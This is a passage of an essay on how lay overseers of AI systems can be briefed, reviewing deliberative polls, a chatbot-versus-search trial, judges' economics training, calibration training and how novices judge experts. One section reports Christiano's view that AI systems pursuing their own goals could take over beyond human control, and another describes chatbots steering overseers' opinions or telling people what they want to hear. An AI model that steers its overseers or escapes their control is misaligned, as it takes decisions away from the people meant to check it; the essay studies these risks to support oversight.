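*Learning from learning in deliberative polls* (Sood, 2011), a Stanford thesis that Fishkin supervised, sets a stricter standard. If a poll is supposed to show what the public would think when informed, the organisers must show that people learned enough and that the learning was not confined to a few questions or a few people. The 2025 forum on AI glasses falls short because its gains were concentrated in definitions. After participants had weighed up sharing their data for AI development, only 13% could say what kind of data language models use.

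Much less is known about how long the knowledge lasts. The reports on the two Meta forums include no later test, and voters in the Oregon experiments answered questions soon after reading the statement. An approver who decides the day after a briefing may not need to remember it for long, but a reviewer who handles files for a year does. Her employer can't determine from these results whether to repeat the course every month or every two years.

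### A chatbot as the briefer

An agency could also let its overseers look things up with a chatbot instead of sending them on a course. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works for politics in *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*. Most of the team worked at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In the main experiment, 1,147 people in Britain rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. Each person then researched two of the four topics, either with a chatbot or with a search engine, and rated the statements again. The other two topics served as a comparison.

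Research with either a chatbot or a search engine increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, but the changes were small. With a chatbot, agreement rose by 0.13 points for true statements and fell by 0.18 for false ones. With a search engine, it rose by 0.08 and fell by 0.10. The statistical model showed no meaningful difference between the two methods. Chatbot users spent about 18 minutes on their research, and search users spent about 20.

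In a second experiment with 1,711 people, the researchers told the chatbot to argue for one side or to support whatever the user already believed. Beliefs in the true and false statements changed about as much as with an ordinary chatbot. This is encouraging, but the result is about belief in facts, and a briefer can also sway a decision by choosing which facts to mention.

The chatbots were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a model from Mistral, all much weaker than today's, so a repeat could well find larger gains. It still wouldn't show whether chatbots teach people well about AI. People know something about immigration and can look up official figures if an answer seems wrong. A caseworker who asks an AI system how it ranks applicants has less to check the answer against, and if the answer is wrong, she may repeat the error in every file she reviews. The Stanford lab reduced this risk in the wearables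 forum by limiting its chatbot to briefing materials that advisers had checked. Its report doesn't compare the scores of participants who used the chatbot with those of participants who didn't.

### Scores that leave out confidence

These studies show that people can learn facts in hours or even minutes. They provide little evidence about calibration, because few recorded how sure people were of each answer. The published results of the Meta forums contain no confidence ratings. In the 2025 table, the right and "incorrect" shares add up to 100%, so any "don't know" answers must count as incorrect, and the table doesn't show how many people were aware that they didn't know.

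On the opinion questions, participants did become more willing to take a position. Before the forum, 13% of the Americans gave no opinion on whether the glasses should record without being prompted. Afterwards, 4% gave none, and most were opposed. People can reasonably object to being filmed without knowing how the camera works, so this need not be overconfidence. It would be more worrying if they became equally decided on a question that depends on how the system works, such as whether it could leak what it records.

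The chatbot trial came a little closer to measuring calibration. The gap between people's ratings of true and false statements is a rough measure of resolution, and research widened it. But we can't tell from a rating of 6 out of 7 how often the person expects to be right, so we can't compare that expectation with the share of answers that were right.

The Oregon experiments did ask about confidence, claim by claim. Ársælsson and Gastil combined it with accuracy in a single score: 2 for a right answer that the voter was confident about, 1 for a right answer she was unsure of, 0 for "don't know", and −1 or −2 for a wrong answer, depending again on how sure she was. Combining them hides calibration, as three invented groups of voters show:

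| Group | Share of answers right | Confidence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65% | All unsure | 0.3 |
| Second | 65% | All confident | 0.6 |
| Third | 80% | All unsure | 0.6 |

If a statement turned the first group into the second, their average score would double, although they had learned nothing and were now too sure of themselves. The average would rise just as much if the statement turned them into the third group, who would have learned a lot and stayed modest. The share of white voters who were both confident and right was about ten percentage points higher among those who had read the statement than among those who hadn't. Some of the readers must have learned the answer, but others may only have become surer of one they would have picked anyway.

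The data are online, so somebody could separate these effects without a new experiment by comparing the share of confident answers that were right among voters who had read a statement and voters who had not. If readers gave many more confident answers but a smaller share of these were right, the statement would have raised their confidence more than their knowledge.

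## How do briefings change what officials, judges and lay panels decide?

A briefing can raise test scores without changing any decisions, and the decisions it does change may be no better than before. Researchers can usually count how many decisions changed, but it's much harder to show that the new ones were better, because important decisions rarely have an agreed right answer.

### Cambridge decides on recombinant DNA

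In 1976, Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. Critics feared that an altered microbe could escape and make people ill. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held two packed hearings and then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on the more dangerous experiments. The council also voted to create a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

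The city manager, James Sullivan, chose residents for the board, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board. He explained in the City of Cambridge's letter of August 1976 that he had decided against a board of scientists because scientists were the ones disagreeing, and few who knew the subject had an open mind. He also decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. The city's health commissioner chaired the board, and another member was a doctor specialising in infectious diseases, so the board knew more about infection than a random group would have.

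Sullivan gave the members the new federal safety guidelines and a good deal of material from both sides. He asked them whether research in P3 laboratories, the second-strictest of four safety levels, could harm public health. They could demand reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT, look at laboratory plans, and seek advice from officials and residents. With Sullivan's approval, they could also hire their own scientific consultants, which made them less dependent on what the two sides chose to tell them. They had about five months before they reported, far longer than a typical briefing.

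The board recommended allowing the research in P3 laboratories under the federal guidelines, with some extra conditions. The city's eventual rules required the universities to put laboratory technicians on their biohazard committees and give workers safety training, according to the National Library of Medicine. Dalton reports in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that the mayor first proposed a complete ban and, when that failed, joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's recommendations.

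Two Harvard scientists on opposite sides of the dispute, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, told The Harvard Crimson that the board had impressed them. Their praise is better evidence than a satisfaction questionnaire, because the board hadn't given at least one of them what he wanted.

The approval also looks right in hindsight. *Recombinant DNA* (Carlson and Goldhaber, 1977) reported that by December 1977 the US National Institutes of Health was already considering looser guidelines, and the feared epidemic has never come. But a board that approved the research without reading anything would also have been right. The extra conditions are better evidence of understanding, since they suggest the board saw that safety depends partly on the people doing the lab work. Cambridge also set up a second citizens' committee to monitor the research, which was sensible because nobody could be sure in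 1977 that the approval was right. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) describes former board members advising that committee.

### Two weeks of economics for judges

From 1976 to 1998, US federal judges could attend a two-week economics course founded by Henry Manne, a legal scholar. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended. Much of the money came from corporations and pro-business foundations. Manne recalled that he asked eleven large companies for $10,000 each, stressing what the course could mean for antitrust law, and that all eleven paid.

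In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) measured the change in each judge's decisions after the course, minus the change over the same period among colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. They did not use judges who never attended as the comparison because the decisions of the two groups were already changing in different ways. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course should have been getting the same kinds of cases as those who had not. Until the late 1980s the course was full and took applicants in order, so the year a judge attended was partly a matter of luck.

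| Outcome | Estimated change after the course |
|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal judges' opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations |
| Appeal judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Share of convicted defendants sent to prison by trial judges | Up 6 percentage points |
| Length of prison sentences | Up about 20% |

After the course, judges wrote more like economists but used no more statistical language than before, and possibly less. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked the course for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses", but most judges seem to have learned its concepts more than its tools for checking a claim.

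The harsher sentences are surprising because criminal law was not a focus of the course. Economic reasoning doesn't clearly favour them either, since heavier penalties may deter crime but prison is expensive. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant for drug crimes. Ash and colleagues suggest this is because lecturers such as Milton Friedman argued for legalising drugs, which would mean that the judges picked up their lecturers' opinions as well as their methods.

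Some of these estimates are fragile. In several versions of the analysis, judges' votes on regulatory agencies were already shifting before they attended the course, so it may have attracted some who were changing their minds anyway. The effects on votes and language also disappear when the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year of work.

Some evidence suggests that the course improved decisions. Ash and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Baye and Wright, who found that parties were less likely to appeal against trained judges' antitrust decisions. But a losing party might also see less point in appealing if the appeal judges had taken the same course, and by the late 1990s about half of appeal cases had at least one such judge on the panel. Other judges did not cite trained judges' opinions more often. Whether the votes against agencies were improvements depends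 largely on one's view of the regulations.

### Judges as gatekeepers of science

In its 1993 *Daubert* decision, the US Supreme Court told federal judges to check that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. They can ask whether the expert's theory is falsifiable (some test could show it to be wrong) and how often the method gives wrong answers. *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony* (Krafka, Dunn and colleagues, 2002) compared surveys of federal judges from 1991 and 1998. By 1998, judges were more likely to examine expert testimony before trial and to limit or exclude it.

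Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges for *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001). The judges overwhelmingly supported their role as gatekeepers of scientific evidence, but only 5% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability and only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rates. Explaining a concept to an interviewer may be harder than using it in court, and the other surveys covered federal judges. Still, many of these judges seem to have been willing to screen evidence with tests they could not explain.

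Knowing what an error rate is can help a judge a great deal. In an exchange reported in Judicature's *Up to the Courts*, a judge asked an expert for his error rate, and the expert said it was zero because every defendant he had testified against had been convicted. A judge who knows the concept can see that this answer is worthless, since a jury's verdict doesn't prove that the expert was right.

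It is less clear whether training helps judges tell good methods from bad ones. CSAFE (2025), a US research centre for forensic statistics, reports that judges with more extensive training said they excluded more evidence. But the survey found no link between judges' training and how reliable they thought different forensic methods were. Training may not have caused the exclusions, since sceptical judges may seek out more of it. If it did, it may have made judges stricter without making them better at telling good methods from bad, so they would reject more good evidence as well as more bad.

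### Training officials to use evidence

Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021), in *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, ran a randomised experiment with about 200 new recruits to the top ranks of Pakistan's civil service, whom they call deputy ministers. Each recruit chose between a self-help book and *Mastering 'Metrics*, a textbook that explains why a randomised trial, which assigns people to a policy by lot, is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation. A lottery weighted by these choices then decided which book each recruit got. Over about a month, the recruits summarised their book in one 1,500-word essay and applied it to their job in another. Three months later they attended an online workshop with half an hour each of presentations, a lecture by one of the book's authors and discussion.

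Two months after the workshop, the officials chose between treating schoolchildren for worms and building school computer labs, a real choice for officials of their rank. They then read a short summary of a trial in which deworming had raised hourly earnings by 13% two decades later, and chose again. Support for deworming rose from 40% to 80% among those who had studied cause and effect, but did not change in the self-help group. The trained officials were also willing to spend about four times as much public money as the self-help group on a randomised trial, and half as much on correlational data.

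The training clearly taught them something, because they also scored 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations higher in the civil service academy's own exams on research methods and public policy. It is less certain that they made a better choice about deworming. The officials were choosing for a small city in Balochistan, and the summary left out the margin of error and the trial's location. Someone who understood the evidence well might have asked how common worms were in that city.

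The researchers chose the textbook, the trial and the two policies, so the experiment was well suited to showing that officials had adopted the textbook's view of evidence. A harder test would be to give officials a badly run randomised trial and a careful study of another kind. If trained officials still preferred the trial, they would have learned to trust the label "randomised" without judging the study's quality, much as an overseer might learn to trust any AI system that comes with an audit certificate.

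Officials sometimes act on research without training. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told some Brazilian mayors that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and gave them template letters. This made the mayors' cities more likely to use such letters. The templates made the research easy to act on, which may have mattered as much as the mayors' ability to judge it.

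Rojas Méndez and Scartascini (2025), in *How Can Behavioral Economics Training Improve Policymakers' Decisions?*, evaluated a course for public officials using the randomised design suggested earlier for caseworkers. Officials who had finished the course showed better decision-making skills. But some of the questions tested concepts taught in the course, so the gain may not carry over to decisions that look different.

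### Comparing people with their own starting beliefs

Sometimes researchers can judge how well a person uses evidence without knowing the right decision. They record what she believed beforehand, show her a new study, and work out how far that study should have moved her. Under some simplifying assumptions, the rule is

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + k \times (\text{study result} - \text{old estimate})$$

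$$k = \frac{v_{\text{old}}}{v_{\text{old}} + v_{\text{study}}}$$

where each $v$ is a variance, the square of the standard deviation, and measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school enrolment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new study finds a rise of 6. If the study's standard deviation is also 1, $k$ is 0.5 and her estimate should rise to 4. If it is 3, $k$ is only 0.1 and her estimate should rise to 2.4. If she treats the second study like the first, she will expect far too much from the programme. Her range of plausible effects will also be about a quarter too narrow.

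Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, ran this kind of test on policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, mostly at development bank workshops and headquarters. At the start, the policymakers knew the least about the programmes but expected the most from them, and were surer of their estimates than the researchers. All three groups then read made-up results. They changed their estimates more after good news than after bad, and paid too little attention to the studies' margins of error. Their final ranges were 31% narrower than they should have been, given their initial estimates.

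The researchers showed no less of this bias than the policymakers, so expertise didn't prevent it. Presentation made some difference, since people responded more sensibly to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a margin of error. A briefer describing an AI system's test results would therefore do better to say "19 right out of 20" or "950 right out of 1,000" than "95% accurate", which doesn't show how many tests were run.

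### When the briefer picks the evidence

Even someone who weighs evidence perfectly can be steered by whoever selects it. Ash and colleagues use an economic theory of persuasion to explain how this could happen to judges who knew their lecturers had an agenda. The judges had good reason to listen, because the lecturers' academic reputations depended on reporting their analysis honestly, but the organisers still chose which analyses the judges heard.

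Suppose, for example, that a company director thinks 60% of the AI systems suppliers offer her are safe, and approves a system only if she is at least 80% sure it is safe. The suppliers choose a test that passes every safe system and 15 of every 40 unsafe ones. Out of 100 systems, 75 pass, and 60 of those are safe. The director knows how lenient the test is, so she is 80% sure of each system that passes and approves all 75. She is perfectly calibrated and nobody has lied to her, but she has approved 15 unsafe systems that a stricter test would have caught.

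A briefed director might do worse. If the suppliers also ran her briefing and taught her that the test is the industry's best, she might be 95% sure of every system that passes. They could steer her just as easily, but she would be overconfident by 15 points and less inclined to ask for another test.

The usual remedies are rival experts, balanced materials and a right to call witnesses. In the example, a rival expert could tell the director about a stricter test. But rival experts may also share interests. Engineers from two competing AI companies might argue for days about whose system is safer without any of them mentioning that the job could be done without AI.

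A briefing can easily look balanced on paper without being balanced, whether by design or by accident. Manne's course had well-known liberal lecturers as well as conservative ones. But according to a former director, the liberal Paul Samuelson usually talked about personal investment, and Orley Ashenfelter lectured on predicting the quality of wine from the weather. George Priest, another lecturer, said that the liberal economists were confined to topics quite unfamiliar to them. Anyone checking a briefing for balance should therefore look at who teaches the contested subjects, and for how long.

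A panel that can call witnesses, as the Cambridge board could, can fill gaps that the organisers left. But its members must first notice the gaps, and beginners often don't know what is missing. Organisers could help by asking each side to name the witness its opponents would least like the panel to hear.

### Checking an AI briefer for steering

A chatbot that briefs thousands of overseers could push them all the same way. In *DeliberationBench* (March 2026), Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx propose checking for this by comparing a chatbot's influence with that of a deliberative poll. They reason that such a poll changes minds fairly, whatever people end up thinking, because participants discuss the issue with fellow citizens and question competing experts.

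Researchers took 65 policy proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects including taxes, climate, voting and AI chatbots. They asked 4,088 Americans for their opinions on some of these proposals before and after a conversation with one of six AI models, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters discussed the proposals with the model, for about ten minutes on average, and the rest chatted with it about travel.

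Across the proposals, opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls. This did not happen in the travel group, so the content of the conversations seems to have mattered. The six models had similar effects, even though people rated some as much more accurate and enjoyable than others. Such ratings are therefore a poor guide to how a briefer influences people.

However, the chatbots did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together. The average gap between them shrank by 0.31 points on an 11-point scale in the deliberative polls but barely changed after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more likely than fellow citizens to tell people what they want to hear, but did not test this.

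The comparison cannot show that a chatbot's influence is good, because the deliberative poll used as the standard also depends on a briefing. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts still have to choose what goes into a poll's materials. Six of the twelve topics came from the 2023 forum on chatbots that Meta ran with Stanford. If those materials were slanted, a chatbot with the same slant would look fair. A chatbot could also match the polls well overall and still steer people on a single question. Hewitt and colleagues recommend examining individual questions where a chatbot and a poll diverge, especially if the difference would benefit the chatbot's maker.

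Few agencies could afford a deliberative poll on every decision they brief people for. As a cheaper check, they could have two rival groups each write a briefing and assign people to read one or the other at random. If 70% of the people with one briefing approve an AI system and only 40% of those with the other do, then much of the outcome depends on who writes the briefing. Similar approval rates would be less conclusive, because both groups may have left out the same thing.

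## Can people learn to judge claims and experts without mastering the subject?

An overseer who can't check a briefer's evidence can still ask what the briefer stands to gain, whether other specialists agree, and what kind of study a claim is based on. Some science education researchers want schools to teach everyone to ask such questions, because nobody can learn enough science to check every claim that affects them.

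### The competent outsider

Feinstein, Allen and Jenkins (2013), in *Outside the pipeline*, argue that education policy concentrates on future scientists and neglects everyone else. They want schools to produce "competent outsiders", nonscientists who can find and make sense of the science relevant to a practical problem. A competent outsider judges a claim partly by the evidence and partly by institutional cues, such as who published it. Osborne, Pimentel and colleagues, in *Science Education in an Age of Misinformation*, also start from the premise that everyone depends on other people's expertise. In Stanford Engineering's *The future of science education*, Jonathan Osborne says young people need to learn how to assess conflicts of interest, evaluate a source's qualifications, and question more rigorously those who go against the consensus.

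These skills are more useful to an approver than to a reviewer. An approver hears from suppliers and auditors, whose motives and qualifications she can look into. A recruiter reviewing a ranking of applicants has only that one source, and she can't work out whether applicant 140 is in the wrong place from knowing who built the ranking system. Osborne's advice about consensus is also useful only where a consensus exists.

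### Twelve hours of lessons in Uganda

The best evidence that people can learn such skills comes from health education. In *Effects of the Informed Health Choices primary school intervention*, Nsangi, Semakula and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 120 Ugandan primary schools into two groups. In one group, teachers attended a two-day workshop and then gave nine 80-minute lessons on 12 ideas, such as that a widely used treatment may not work and that small studies can mislead. The other schools taught as usual. The children, mostly aged 10 to 12, took a test of 24 multiple-choice questions at the end of the term and again a year later. Guessing would have produced an average score of 39%.

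| | Taught | Not taught |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, end of term | 62.4% | 43.1% |
| Average score, one year later | 68.7% | 53.0% |
| Passed (13 of 24 right), one year later | 80.1% | 51.5% |
| Mastered the ideas (20 of 24 right), one year later | 28.9% | 4.9% |

This is a large effect for 12 hours of teaching, and it lasted. Many children missed the second test, especially in the schools that did not receive the teaching, but even under the most pessimistic assumption about who was missing, the taught children still scored 6.4 points higher on average.

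The lessons worked least well on conflicts of interest, the subject Osborne puts first. A year later, 47% of the taught children got both questions about them right, compared with 37% of the others. After statistical adjustment, the gain was about 11 percentage points, no bigger than the gain on an idea the lessons didn't cover, that someone can recover after a treatment without the treatment having caused it. The gain was 27 points for the idea that an expert's opinion is not enough on its own. So the children learned to doubt experts in general more readily than they learned to spot why a particular expert might mislead them.

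The taught children also seem to have used the skill less than they could have. They were only about four percentage points more likely than untaught children to say they had thought about the basis of the last treatment claim they heard, and that difference could easily be chance.

Chesire, Kaseje and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of the Informed Health Choices secondary school intervention*, followed up a shorter course of ten 40-minute lessons in 80 Kenyan secondary schools. At the end of term, 62% of the taught students passed, compared with 34% of untaught students. A year later the figures were 53% and 32%. The same trial in Rwanda and Uganda had similar results after a year. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* pools all three trials, which covered 244 schools and 11,344 students.

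The Kenyan teachers are closer to lay overseers than their students are. They attended a two-day workshop and then taught the lessons, and a year later 30 of the 33 who took the test reached the mastery score, compared with 7 of 34 teachers in the other schools. But nearly all of them had degrees, and preparing and giving ten lessons is far more practice than most briefings offer. Ugandan parents who only listened to a podcast on these ideas did worse, losing much of their initial gain within a year (Semakula, Nsangi and colleagues, 2020, *Effects of the Informed Health Choices podcast*).

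Most of the 12 ideas would apply to AI. If a supplier tells an agency that its system has halved the number of bad hires, a caseworker can ask "compared with what?" and "out of how many?" without knowing what a neural network is. But the lessons and the tests were both about treatments, so it is unclear whether the students would ask those questions about anything else. Chesire and colleagues acknowledge that tests matched this closely to the teaching tend to show larger effects.

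### Did confidence keep pace?

The researchers didn't ask students how sure they were of each answer, so nobody can calculate calibration from these trials. They did ask how easy students would find it to judge whether research results are trustworthy. In Kenya, the answers moved in the opposite direction to the scores:

| Taught students' advantage over untaught students | End of term | One year later |
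|---|---|---|
| Average test score | 14.1 points | 9.1 points |
| Share who would find judging research results easy | 4.2 points | 11.5 points |

The Ugandan primary schools show a weaker version of this. Just after the lessons, taught children were four points less likely than the others to call this kind of judgement easy, as one would hope after they had learned how studies can mislead. A year later they were no longer less likely to call it easy, and their advantage in test scores had shrunk from 20 points to 17.

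A briefing may wear off in this way, with people forgetting the details but remembering that they took the course. The evidence is only suggestive, because about a quarter of the Kenyan students missed the second test, and students who find something easy are not necessarily overconfident about it. One result from Uganda also counts against this idea. Of the children who had taken the lessons, 20% were very sure that the last treatment claim they had heard was true, compared with 25% of those who had not.

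### Leaving the page

A narrower skill may be quicker to teach. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched historians, Stanford undergraduates and professional fact checkers evaluate live websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site, where official-looking logos and domain names often misled them. The fact checkers read laterally, leaving the site almost at once and opening new tabs to see what others said about the organisation behind it. They reached better conclusions in a fraction of the time. The historians had doctorates and evaluated sources for a living, so general education evidently did not substitute for lateral reading.

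In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), high school teachers gave six one-hour lessons in lateral reading over three months. Their students became better at judging credibility than students in matched classes without the lessons. In *Lateral reading* (Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), college students who learned the method in an online course, taken in their own time, also improved. Both studies scored what students did with a website, but neither measured how sure they were of their verdict.

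Lateral reading depends on someone independent having already examined the source. That has usually happened for a well-known lobby group, but it's less likely for a supplier whose hiring system came out last spring. A search for that supplier may turn up only pages that repeat its press release.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Sometimes both sources are respectable and they contradict each other. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could then be justified in trusting one more than the other, and lists five kinds of evidence she might use:

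- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other;
- how many other experts agree with each side;
- what other experts think of the two, including their formal credentials;
- the experts' interests and biases;
- their track records.

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's premises are true. But she may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and Goldman thinks she can reasonably take this as a sign that the first has more expertise. He is warier of quick and fluent answers, since a well-coached witness can give those too.

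Counting heads works only if the experts think at least partly for themselves. Suppose a novice is undecided about a claim, and each expert is right 80% of the time. When the first expert endorses the claim, the odds that it is true go from 1:1 to 4:1, or 80%. A second endorsement changes the odds like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first endorses, claim true})}{P(\text{second agrees} \mid \text{first endorses, claim false})}$$

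If the second expert worked independently, the fraction is 0.8/0.2 and the odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1, a probability of about 94%. If the second expert would have agreed with the first whether or not the claim was true, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay at 4:1, no matter how many such experts are added.

On interests, Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies funded by non-profit organisations, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

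Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Few people can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomers were right. Experts whose predictions have been confirmed can vouch for other experts.

### A live disagreement about AI

Two views that appeared within a day of each other in November 2026 make a good test of Goldman's list. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and people would be powerless to stop them (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year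 at about 10%*). Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

Each side has a partial answer to the other's evidence. Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks like these, where success is easy to verify, and open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. But a takeover might happen before hospitals and ministries reorganise. Christiano thinks that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be beyond human control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

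A novice can't judge who won this exchange, but she learns better questions to ask, such as whether AI research is more like proving theorems or writing a good paper, and whether an AI system could gain power without going through slow institutions. She would learn more if the two sides had to answer each other in front of her, as rival experts do before a citizens' panel.

**The number of experts** on each side is weaker evidence when their views aren't independent. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) describes an equally alarming message from Geoffrey Hinton at the same event, but Hinton organises the lectures, so his agreement with the invited speaker is not very surprising. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, already expected faster change when Christiano's interview pushed him further, so his view is only partly independent of Christiano's. The three signatories on the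 other side are co-authors, so they also count as fewer than three independent voices.

**Credentials.** Christiano invented a standard method of training AI systems from human feedback and was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. This is strong evidence that he knows how AI systems learn, but weaker evidence that he knows how governments and companies would respond to a dangerous AI system, which Kapoor and colleagues have studied more. A novice who relies on credentials must first decide which subject the question belongs to, and the two sides partly disagree about that.

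**Interests.** Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, though he stresses that he speaks as a private citizen, and heads a research centre whose work looks more important if a takeover is likely. Kapoor and colleagues set out their view in the post that launched their non-profit organisation, which is based on that view. Both sides therefore have a stake in being right, so comparing their interests does little to help a lay overseer choose between them. It is more useful for judging Christiano's advice that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they are better protected against theft. OpenAI is unlikely to welcome that advice, so loyalty to OpenAI is a poor explanation for it.

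**Track records.** These ought to settle the matter eventually, but they will be slow to do so. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk of a takeover in the next year at 1%, against Christiano's 10%, and a novice trusts them equally. If the year passes without a takeover, her trust in the sceptic should rise only to

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 0.90} \approx 52\%$$

Experts' earlier forecasts help a little in judging them. In 2022 Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. That is one miss, and he expected too little from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected the view of it as a potential superintelligence. A thesis that broad is hard to judge after 19 months, since rapid progress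 in AI is compatible with slow change everywhere else.

Goldman's list therefore doesn't show which side to believe here. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further, arguing that philosophers should stop looking for a general solution because such methods won't reliably give a novice a better-justified judgement.

An approver may not need to decide which expert is right, though. If she gives equal weight to an expert who says 10% and one who says 0.1%, her own estimate is about 5%. If she gives the first expert only a fifth of the weight, it is still about 2%. If she thinks a precaution is worth taking at any risk above 1%, she can approve it in either case. But anyone she gives weight to can raise her average by naming a large enough number, so she still needs Goldman's tests to decide who gets any weight at all. The tests are better suited to that than to choosing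 between two serious researchers.

### Learning to talk like a specialist

An overseer would get more out of the arguments if she could follow them as an insider does. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently with specialists without being able to do their work. They test for it with an imitation game, in which a specialist judge sends written questions to two hidden people, another specialist and someone pretending to be one. If judges can't tell them apart, the pretender has interactional expertise.

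Collins, who had spent decades studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, played the game himself. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same seven questions, and nine other researchers in the field compared the answers. Seven could not decide which of the two was the physicist, and two chose Collins. In other rounds, colour-blind people were good at passing as people with normal colour vision, having heard others talk about colour all their lives. People with normal vision were much worse at passing as colour-blind.

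Collins and Evans think this expertise comes from long immersion in specialists' conversation, and that reading alone won't provide it. Such immersion normally takes years, so a two-week briefing can't supply the expertise. An agency could instead employ someone who already has it, and who would sit with the lay overseers and tell them when an expert has dodged a question.

Passing the game would not prove that someone can oversee an AI system either. The judges assess what people say, and a person can discuss a system's failures convincingly without being able to find one in a stack of files.

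### When education divides people

So far the novice has wanted the right answer, whatever it is. But on some subjects people prefer one answer, and education may make them better at defending it. In 2017 Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff used a large American survey to study beliefs about six scientific topics. On stem cell research, the Big Bang, human evolution and climate change, beliefs differed by political or religious identity, and the differences were larger among people with more education and scientific knowledge. They found little sign of this pattern on nanotechnology or genetically modified food. On all six topics, people who trusted science more were more likely to accept its findings.

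The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that education caused their views to diverge. Better-educated people may simply know more about which opinion goes with their side. In 2021, Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised a related problem with experiments on politically motivated reasoning. Someone who doubts a study because it contradicts everything she has read may be reasoning sensibly from her existing beliefs, even if they match her party's.

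Others have found that the pattern is less general than it looks. In 2023 Pennycook, Bence Bago and Jonathan McPhetres reported surprisingly little partisan disagreement across many contentious scientific issues. People who reasoned better mostly held more pro-scientific beliefs, and basic scientific knowledge predicted those beliefs most consistently. Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported in 2018 that telling Americans how strongly climate scientists agree brought liberals and conservatives closer together, including highly educated ones.

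The risk for an agency depends on whether its overseers already hold partisan views on the question. Caseworkers probably have none about how a system ranks applicants, but members of a citizens' panel may well have them about whether the state should restrict AI companies. The organiser could check by giving half the panel a study in which an AI system does well and the other half the same study with the result reversed. If members find fault with the method mainly when they dislike the result, they are using their new skills to defend the opinions they arrived with.

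## Can good calibration be taught in hours?

Someone who learns that she is right only 75% of the time when she says she is 90% sure can start saying 75%. Calibration training mostly consists of showing people this kind of record. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people answer 200 general-knowledge questions in each of 11 sessions, state a probability for every answer, and study detailed feedback after each session. Participants improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A three-session version produced the same pattern.

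The improvement came so fast that Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected people had learned to make simple adjustments to the numbers they reported. If so, overseer A's manager could do the same thing by subtracting ten points from every number A reports. This would also explain why the gains carried over so poorly to other tasks. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest improvement on several related tasks and none on two others.

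### What was left a year later

Fifteen of the trainees provided usable results in a follow-up three months to a year after their training (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, 1980). They answered 500 questions, such as which of two cities has more people. Twelve untrained people and eight researchers and assistants who knew the literature on overconfidence answered them too.

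| | Untrained | Trained earlier | Knew the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence | 5.7 points | −2.9 points | −6.8 points |
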